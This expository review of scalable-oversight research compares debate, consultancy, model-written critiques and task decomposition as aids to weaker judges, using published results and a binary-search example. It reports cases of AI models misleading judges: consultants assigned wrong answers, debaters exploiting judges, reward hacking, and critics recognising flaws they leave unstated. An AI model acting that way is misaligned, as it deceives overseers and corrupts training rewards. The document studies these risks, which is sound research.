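# Comparing AI critiques and task decomposition with debate and consultancy as aids to human oversight

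## Four ways of using a strong model to help a weaker judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where the system knows more than its supervisor. The problem arises from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers train the first model to earn high ones. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people can't, the training teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

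An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which stronger models give a judge information before the judge decides whether an answer is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model standing in for one. The decision can serve as a reward label in training, or it can be an everyday choice about whether to rely on a chatbot's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that in training, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward.

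Researchers have compared debate and consultancy many times on the same questions. They have mostly tested model-written critiques and task decomposition on other material, with other measures, so it is hard to say which kind of help is best.

### Making a judge weak on purpose

An experimenter needs to know the right answers to score the judge, so experiments can't test the case people worry about, in which nobody knows them. Experimenters can instead use questions with known answers and handicap the judge.

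Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed practising alignment on models that already outdo some people at some task. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, an early large language model that had been trained on a great deal of medical text but had no particular tendency to give the best advice it could. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the idea into an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of the experts who mark the result at the end. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with the answer keys of existing multiple-choice tests. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) took the same shortcut in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

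Studies have handicapped the judge in different ways. Michael and colleagues hid information by asking about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Each round of argument could reveal, on average, at most 1.8% of a story in verified quotations. Bowman and colleagues limited time, allowing five minutes with a story that takes fifteen to thirty to read. For a second test, they used exam questions on specialist subjects that their participants had mostly never studied. Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge a stronger one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to the stronger model but not to the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people with no expertise in the scientific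 developments under debate. For their model judges, they relied on benchmark rankings to establish that the debater was more capable, a measure they describe as limited.

These handicaps need different remedies. A quotation can make up for not having the text, but it does little for a judge who has the whole text and can't follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues expect this second handicap to be part of the long-run gap between people and superhuman systems. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) separates experiments in which the debaters are more capable than the judge, better informed, or equal to the judge, and pairs each with its own baseline. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*: "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

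Handicapping the judge sometimes fails to make them weaker than the model. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two groups of five people, one participant working alone beat the model's best result, and the researchers excluded both participants from the analysis.

### The four formats

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced debate as a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge names the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question. They expected debates to stay short because good players follow a single line of argument down to something the judge can check, instead of listing everything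 relevant.

The original debate rules let both agents give the same answer. Most later experiments have used stricter rules. Researchers choose two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and assign each debater one to defend. Kenton and colleagues also tried open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues loosened the rules further by having a proposer write an answer and a critic say whether it agrees.

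Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a baseline to find out what the second debater adds. The judge still sees two candidate answers but talks to a single consultant, who is assigned one of them to defend and has a 50% chance of getting the wrong one. The judge and consultant alternate until the judge ends the exchange. The consultant gets twice a debater's length limit, so a round of either format can hold the same amount of argument. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert is actively misleading half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would never give makes the baseline artificially weak. They prefer open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. This is also closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether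 to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

In critique-assisted evaluation, a person rates or corrects an answer after reading a model's criticism of it. The method comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Judges saw a text, a question about it, one answer (a summary) and up to eight model-written critiques. They then listed every flaw worth mentioning, whether or not they took it from the critiques, and rated the answer from 1 to 7. The critic must write a critique even when the answer is perfect. To offset this, Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to estimate whether an answer has any flaw and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. They computed each estimate from the probabilities the model gives to the words "Yes" and "No", as Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]), and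 showed judges the helpfulness score beside each critique.

Factored decomposition splits a question into parts that separate copies of a model answer, each with little context. It goes back to *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), where the method is called Iterated Amplification. A person faced with a question Q asks a copy of the model a subquestion Q₁, gets an answer A₁, continues in this way up to Qₖ and Aₖ, and then writes the final answer A. The person does not need to see all the material. For a hundred-page design document, it may be enough to look at small parts. In the full method, the model then learns to predict A directly, so the person has a better model to help in the next round. Christiano and colleagues saw the main difference from debate as being that an independent copy with no stake in the result answers the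 subquestions, rather than a debater defending a position.

The formats are closely related. Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate began as a variant of breaking questions into smaller ones, and Irving and colleagues made the relationship precise with an analogy from complexity theory. The analogy treats the judge as a fast procedure H that returns yes or no. A judge working alone on a question q can settle only H(q). A judge who checks one model's proposal x can settle whether ∃x H(q, x), that is, whether some proposal passes the check. With one round of objections y, the judge can settle whether ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), that is, whether some answer survives every objection. Saunders and colleagues place critiques at this level, and sketch a two-step debate in which the judge calls an answer good if and only if the critique of it is not helpful. Longer debates can settle harder questions. If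 the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, and so does decomposition carried to polynomial depth. The argument assumes perfect players and a judge who makes no mistakes at the last step, so it shows what the formats could achieve in principle but not how people do with them.

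### One program in all four formats

Binary search finds a number (the key) in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the key, and repeating. Suppose the specification requires the program to return the key's position in any sorted array of integers, or −1 if the key is absent. The program below simplifies one that Bloch wrote for Java's standard library and described in *Extra, Extra* (2006).

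```java
static int find(int[] a, int key) {
    int lo = 0, hi = a.length - 1;
    while (lo <= hi) {
        int mid = (lo + hi) / 2;
        if (a[mid] < key) lo = mid + 1;
        else if (a[mid] > key) hi = mid - 1;
        else return mid;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The bug is in line 4. A Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If an array has 1.5 billion numbers and the key is in the upper half, then after one pass `lo` is 750,000,000 and `hi` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum exceeds the limit and wraps round to a negative number, so the program crashes when it looks for an element at a negative position. Writing `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` instead avoids the problem. Bloch reports that the bug was in the Java library for about nine years, and for two decades in a textbook version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested.

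Ordinary tests don't catch it because they don't use a billion numbers. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more everyday example. ChatGPT wrote a function that should return a sorted list but loses the order in its final line, and the function still passes every test in a standard benchmark.

In this example, the judge must decide whether the program meets its specification, and the correct answer is no. The judge reads code competently but has forgotten that integers have a maximum value.

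In consultancy, the judge reads the program and two options, "meets the specification" and "does not". A consultant assigned to defend the program can do so without saying anything false about any case the judge raises. It explains that the loop must end because each pass halves the range left to search. If the judge asks about an empty array, the consultant correctly replies that the loop never starts and the program returns −1. Nothing in the conversation points to line 4 unless the judge happens to ask about enormous arrays. If the consultant had been assigned the other side, it would have named that line and the array of 1.5 billion numbers, making the judge's decision easy. Either way, the judge returns a choice, often with a probability. In open consultancy, a model that wrote the program and missed the overflow will give much the same confident defence, even without being told to mislead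 anyone.

In debate, the judge reads both an attack and a defence. The attacker writes that `lo + hi` can exceed the largest integer and gives the array. The defender might reply that nobody searches 1.5 billion numbers at once, or that the average of two positions must lie between them. The attacker can then point to the words "any sorted array" and write out the addition. The dispute now depends on one sum and one fact about Java, which the judge can check before choosing a side.

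In the proposer–critic form, the judge sees one program and returns "correct" or "incorrect", and the critic does not have to argue that the program is wrong. A critic that misses the overflow will agree with the proposer, so the judge gets two endorsements of a broken program.

In critique-assisted evaluation, the judge reads the program alongside a handful of critiques, and nobody defends the program. The critiques might be these: the variable names are terse, a comment would help, the loop skips the last element (untrue), and line 4 overflows. The judge decides which complaints are real, adds any others, and returns a list of flaws with a rating. If the program were sound, the critic would still have to write something, and the judge would have to recognise that the complaints had no substance.

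In factored decomposition, the judge asks separate questions about parts of the program instead of reading an argument about the whole. The judge asks whether the loop always ends, whether the stretch between `lo` and `hi` always keeps the key, and whether line 4 always yields a position between `lo` and `hi`. Separate copies of the model answer, each seeing little beyond its own subquestion. The copy that gets line 4 has only a small problem in integer arithmetic to solve, and a capable model should spot the overflow. The judge then combines the replies and answers no to the original question, because line 4 fails on very large arrays. The result depends heavily on how the subquestions are worded, though. Bentley described his version of the line as taking the average of the two bounds, rounded down. A judge who asks whether line 4 computes an average may well get a yes, and will then reach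 a wrong answer from replies that each looked fine.

### What the judge returns

| Format | Who supplies the answer | Answers the judge sees | Must anyone defend a falsehood? | What the judge returns | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The researchers; in open consultancy, the model chooses or writes it | Two, or one if the model writes it | Yes, half the time; no in open consultancy | A choice between answers, or a verdict on one | Judge accuracy; macro-F1 for verdicts |
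| Debate | The researchers; in proposer–critic debate, the proposer | Two; one in proposer–critic debate | Yes, one debater every time; no in proposer–critic debate | A choice between answers, or a verdict on one | Judge accuracy; macro-F1 for verdicts |
| Critique-assisted evaluation | A model or a person, beforehand | One | No, but the critic must object even to a perfect answer | A list of flaws and a rating | Number of valid flaws found; ratings |
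| Factored decomposition | The judge, from the model's sub-answers | None until the judge has assembled one | No | An assembled answer | Accuracy of the final answer |

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's final decision is correct. An F1 score for wrong answers combines precision (P, the share of answers the judge called wrong that were wrong) with recall (R, the share of wrong answers the judge caught), as 2PR / (P + R). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of that score and the matching score for right answers. Elasky and colleagues use it because a judge who always gives the same verdict can still have high accuracy. If 70% of the programs are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70%, but an F1 score of 0.82 for correct programs and 0 for incorrect ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41.

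The formats are hard to compare mainly because the judge returns something different in each. A choice between two answers, a verdict on one answer, a list of flaws and an assembled answer can't be scored on the same scale. In the binary search example, a debate judge who picks "does not meet the specification" is marked correct. A judge who lists the overflow along with two trivial flaws and rates the program 5 out of 7 has found the same bug, but whether that counts as a correct decision depends on the cutoff chosen for rejection. The two-step rule of Saunders and colleagues, which rejects any answer that has a helpful critique, would turn the list into a verdict, but it would also reject a correct program over one fair complaint about a variable name. The judge who assembled an answer from parts never had a finished answer to accept or reject. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider even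 judge accuracy, the measure that debate and consultancy share, the wrong basis for comparing those two.

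## The debate and consultancy experiments that set the pattern

Most comparisons of debate with consultancy follow a design that Michael and colleagues developed at New York University in 2022 and 2023. Each question has two possible answers, and debaters and consultants are assigned one to argue for. The judge can't see the source text, and each method is scored by how often the judge chooses the correct answer.

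### A story the judge cannot read

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice comprehension questions about long texts. Its creators had some readers answer with unlimited time and others after 45 seconds with the text. Michael and colleagues used questions that most of the timed readers and none of the untimed readers got wrong, so each question was hard but had a clear answer. They kept two of the four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The texts were old science-fiction stories, so judges couldn't rely on general knowledge. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

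Debaters could quote from the story, and the interface highlighted genuine quotations, but anything else they wrote might be false. In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained that hidden stories became a common choice because repeatable tests of oversight are hard to devise.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues had already tried debates of one and two turns on QuALITY, without a significant gain in judge accuracy. Michael and colleagues let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. They scored each judge by

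S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who stops at once and says 50–50 scores −1. Someone who ends up 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.3, so misplaced confidence is expensive.

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The average score was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy, so the average consultancy judge would have scored higher by answering 50–50 immediately.

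Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong decision, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant. In a debate, the opposing debater would have had a strong incentive to quote it.

Michael and colleagues didn't think of consultancy until June 2023, four months into data collection, and the set of debaters changed over those months. They ran partial checks for this, but with a p-value of 0.04, even a small bias could remove the result's statistical significance. Debate's advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges in consultancies, where they were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

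### Models that argue well enough

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues kept the hidden stories and tried to make the debaters more persuasive. At each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen arguments and a second copy of the model picked the most persuasive one, a form of best-of-N sampling. Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds and at most 900 words.

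| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Question and answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The unaided figure for people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, since nobody can meet the same question fresh twice. For the model, Khan and colleagues also measured a judge who could read the whole story, and who got 92.5% right. That allows a calculation of how much of the handicap each format removes:

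(accuracy with the format − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with the full text − unaided accuracy).

Debate recovers about 60% of the gap. Consultancy recovers about 13%, calculated from the figures in the table as (54 − 48) / (92.5 − 48).

The model judge's 54% accuracy in consultancy was low partly because the format is weak and partly because the judge accepted wrong answers too readily. If a judge accepts the consultant's answer with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong, and the two cases are equally common, the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b) / 2. A judge that accepts every answer therefore scores 50%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) pointed out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. An acceptance rate of 90% and an accuracy of 54% would mean it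 accepted about 94% of the right answers and 86% of the wrong ones. Human judges were harder to fool, and the gap between debate and consultancy was 10 points for them, compared with 22 for the model.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. The model judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. This matters because developers would reward models in training for persuading the judge, and it is probably the paper's best evidence for debate.

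Much of the benefit came from the quotations, though. GPT-4-Turbo judged more accurately from quotations alone than from quotations with arguments, and it did worst with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can supply evidence the judge can trust.

The researchers chose QuALITY after trying debate on ten other benchmarks. In those trials, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate beat the ordinary ways of prompting a single model on only one benchmark. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from debates between copies of GPT-4. On many of the questions, a model assigned a wrong answer conceded or pointed out its own mistakes. Models rarely did this on QuALITY, where the long stories gave them plenty to quote. The best-known results for debate therefore come from a task chosen partly because models could debate it.

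### How much the second side adds

Consultancy differs from debate in two ways at once: the judge hears only one side, and nobody replies to it. Arnesen and colleagues separated these, again with hidden QuALITY stories. They first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge that was less inclined to agree with whoever was talking, then compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
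|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Hearing the case for both answers accounts for seven of the nine points of accuracy between consultancy and debate, so rebuttal can account for at most two. The judge was also equally accurate after one-turn debates, which contain no rebuttal, and two-turn debates. Either these debaters, built on a small 8-billion-parameter model, were bad at rebuttal, or the judge made no use of it.

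The experiment mainly aimed to train models to win. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but showed no clear trend as the consultants improved. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. Carro and colleagues cite two later studies of debate as a training method, both from 2026. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

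### Questions with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside reading comprehension. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, keeping the two answer options and the assigned positions. Three tasks were extractive, meaning that the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Five were closed, with nothing hidden from the judge, and covered general knowledge, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, and graduate-level science. The ninth combined text and images, all visible to the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the arguments, and four models of different strength served as judges.

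Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. The results were less clear when debate was compared with a judge answering alone. On the extractive tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the text helped more. On the closed tasks, debate improved GPT-3.5's performance (p = 0.037) and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's. It made Gemma 7B worse, as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images.

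Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Those two judges' results suggest that debate gives a small benefit or none when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, and that beating direct answering would be much stronger evidence for debate. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates.

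Some of the failures support that suspicion. Kenton and colleagues read twelve logic-task debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Eleven of the wrong verdicts were caused by errors in the judge's logic, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

For the open versions, Kenton and colleagues reused the existing conversations in which the model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. The model chose correctly on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images. These percentages affect how to interpret a judge's accuracy, because in open consultancy a judge who always believes the model scores 84% on the closed tasks without catching any mistakes.

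The judges came fairly close to doing that. In open consultancy they were usually right when the consultant was right and usually wrong when it was wrong. In open debate they caught far more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers. On the extractive tasks, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both formats, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Open debate could still be the better choice if, as Elasky and colleagues argue, accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one.

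### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike judges who know nothing about a science-fiction story, people judging claims about COVID-19 may already have opinions to defend. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge whether specific claims about the disease were true, both before and after the conversation. The debaters and consultants were all GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite.

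Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Consultancy was especially harmful when the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right, with only about half of those judges keeping the right answer. Final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy among people with mainstream views, and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics was not statistically significant.

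The sceptics started out almost as accurate as everyone else, at around 60%, so their general views can't have misled them much on these particular claims. The study is therefore a better test of judges with opinions in general than of judges with wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the judge. In debate, it was as accurate as people, at 69.8%, and it reached 78.5% when it took on a persona with a given background and beliefs and the debaters knew that persona.

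In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a larger experiment with nothing hidden, on little-known scientific and technical developments. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, under one of several formats, and Claude Opus 4.5 made the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those in consultancy. The debate group started below chance, so guessing again would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The final scores, which were about nine points apart, are therefore a fairer comparison of the formats than the gains.

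The title of the paper says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. The results are more mixed than that. These are the scores of six model judges that the researchers left with whatever beliefs they already had:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
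| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges already knew the answers, so debate could add little and might confuse them. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a general belief about each topic, false in half the cases, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did gain significantly from debate, by about 7 and 10 points. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. That would fit the results from the hidden stories, but it is still a guess because the study did not vary how much the judge knew while holding everything else fixed.

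### What the design takes for granted

Later studies have changed the topics, the models and the judges, but most have kept the same basic choices. These suit debate and consultancy well:

- The judge starts with two finished answers, exactly one of them right.
- The researchers assign the positions.
- Guessing gives 50%, whatever the model itself believes.
- In the hidden-passage experiments, the judge depends on advocates to choose and quote the evidence.
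- The help arrives as a conversation, often with a cap on its length.
- The judge returns a choice between the two answers, and the score is judge accuracy.

Kenton and colleagues suggest other protocols for future work, including "debate with cross-examination", in which debaters can question each other, and "iterated amplification", the scheme behind factored decomposition. Their suggestions don't include critiques. They mention the self-critique method of Saunders and colleagues only when reviewing earlier work, in a list of proposals that researchers could in principle test by sandwiching.

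## Model-written critiques of summaries and code

Researchers at OpenAI did the best-known work on critiques, largely separately from the debate experiments. Their two main studies, from 2022 and 2024, gave people one answer instead of two and recorded which flaws those people found. The models used in the studies are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how good AI critics are today.

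### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues worked on topic-based summarisation, in which a person or model summarises what a text contains about one topic, such as the tension in a short story. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for about 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose topics for which a keyword search wouldn't be enough.

The critic learned by imitating contractors. They first wrote summaries for a GPT-3-style model to copy, then criticised that model's summaries, and finally marked which model-written critiques were valid and helpful. A single model learned all of these tasks together, so the critic was exactly as capable as the summariser. Saunders and colleagues wanted this because the critic should then be able to recognise any mistake the summariser could. Because they used no reinforcement learning, they thought the critic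 was unlikely to raise a point that no contractor would have written.

In the main experiment, each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, a contractor wrote one honestly, and the same contractor wrote a third with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six other contractors each reviewed one summary, so every summary had one reviewer with critiques and one without. Reviewers could see the passage but were told to read only as much as they needed, and they had no time limit.

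Reviewers shown the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. They mostly adopted the critiques with a click, and edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. Most of the extra flaws were minor, typically something the summary had left out, though reviewers also found more major and critical ones. With critiques, reviewers found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

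The help cost almost no time. In an earlier trial, Saunders and colleagues varied the number of critiques:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Flaws found per summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledged that people understand this task well and need only about ten minutes for a summary, which left little time to save.

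The lower ratings are harder to interpret, because reviewers may have become better informed or may just have become fussier after reading eight critiques. Saunders and colleagues recognised that a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a good critique of a poor one.

The deliberately misleading summaries offer a partial check, because their writers knew what was wrong with them. Reviewers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it. The writers also judged whether the reviewers' critiques were valid, and accepted 73% of those written without help and 71% of those written with it. Help raised the number of valid critiques from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. That increase is tolerable if the critiques are only suggestions, but more serious if one critique is enough to reject a summary.

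### Flaws the critic recognises but doesn't state

A critic can only help with flaws it puts into words. To find out how much it leaves unstated, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating an answer (G), discriminating between good and bad answers (D), and critiquing them (C). They measured all three by the quality of the answers each would select:

- **G:** Take one answer from the model, with no selection.
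- **D:** Sample two answers and keep the one the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
- **C:** Sample two answers, have the model criticise each, and keep the one whose critique a person considers less serious. An invalid critique counts as the least serious.

If D beats G, the model can identify some of its own bad answers. If C beats G, its critiques help a person identify them. If D beats C, the model can detect that an answer is wrong more often than its critiques can show a person what is wrong with it.

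On summaries, D beat C, and both beat G. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, but the gap between D and C was about the same at every size.

This gap matters if developers use critiques to decide which answers to reward. If a model writes an answer with a flaw that it can recognise but doesn't explain, the judge sees no complaint and rewards the answer, so training encourages more flaws of that kind. Saunders and colleagues think it would be even worse if C fell below G. The model could then write some good answers but couldn't explain why the bad ones were worse, so training couldn't steer it towards the good ones.

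The gap is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. A model might guess that a summary is flawed because it recognises a careless contractor's style, without noticing any particular mistake. C has an unfair advantage too. A person checks the critique, so a lucky guess counts, which may be why C was higher than D on addition problems and on a set of reading-comprehension questions.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran into a similar difficulty with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained discriminators, models that predict whether someone has inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Because the discriminator missed so much of what critics could find, its performance is a poor upper limit on what critics know. McAleese and colleagues left the question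 to future work.

Newer evidence suggests that checking can be much easier than answering. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but the verdicts in their critiques matched those of a much stronger model 88% to 96% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest, got 15.7% of answers right and reached 95.3% agreement. However, agreement can be high simply because most answers deserve the same verdict, and it doesn't measure whether a person would find the critique convincing.

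### Inserted bugs and natural ones

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to Python programs that ChatGPT had written for users. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family that attached comments to quoted lines of code.

The critic was tested on two sets of bugs. For the first, contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They had access to a critic while doing this, and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The second set consisted of natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers. The inserted bugs were harder to find and more severe, but they weren't typical of ChatGPT's mistakes. The natural bugs were mistakes ChatGPT had actually made, but the set included only those that someone had been able to spot.

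CriticGPT was trained to write critiques using RLHF. Contractors compared several critiques of the same program and rated them on whether they named the known bug, missed anything serious, or included a nitpick or a made-up problem. They also gave each critique an overall rating, which a reward model was trained to predict.

Because the bugs were known, contractors could judge a critique by whether it identified them rather than by how helpful it sounded. They agreed much more about whether a critique had named a particular bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When McAleese and colleagues left the inserted bugs out of the training data, the critics became much worse.

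The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs, and contractors preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

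These percentages record how often a third person preferred one source's critique to another's, so 50% would mean that the two sources did equally well. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that people helped by CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is also a preference rate, since contractors preferred the critiques of assisted people 60.4% of the time. It doesn't measure how often either group would have accepted a broken program.

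### Invented bugs

Longer critiques catch more bugs, and they also contain more nitpicks and invented problems. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by sampling 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

r + λh,

where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much extra length is worth. A higher λ gives more real bugs and more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for RLHF. Finding out would require a separate round of data collection and training for each one, which they considered too expensive.

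Adding a person improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and invented bugs. Contractors assisted by CriticGPT started with its comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs. Compared with reviews by people working alone, they were much more comprehensive but had more invented bugs. The contractors seem to have helped more by removing bad comments than by finding new bugs.

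OpenAI admitted in its announcement that trainers sometimes label an answer wrongly after reading a critique that describes a nonexistent problem.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it flagged a problem, a person looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% did similarly badly. This is good evidence that CriticGPT was useful for deciding what to re-check, but weaker evidence that critiques improve judgment, because only the 24% figure was limited to answers CriticGPT had flagged.

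By 2025, OpenAI had a successor in everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues described a reviewer that can run code and read a whole project. It aims to make only those comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a missed bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. Trębacz and colleagues accept that their reviewer will miss some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. But for a model that scores code during training, they would rather have false alarms than missed mistakes. This matches Elasky and colleagues' view that wrongly accepting an answer is the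 worse error in training. A critic that works best for developers may therefore be unsuitable for producing rewards.

Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That suggests the comments were useful, but a developer can also act on a mistaken comment, and the figure doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team might treat a clean review as a guarantee.

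### Turning flaws into verdicts

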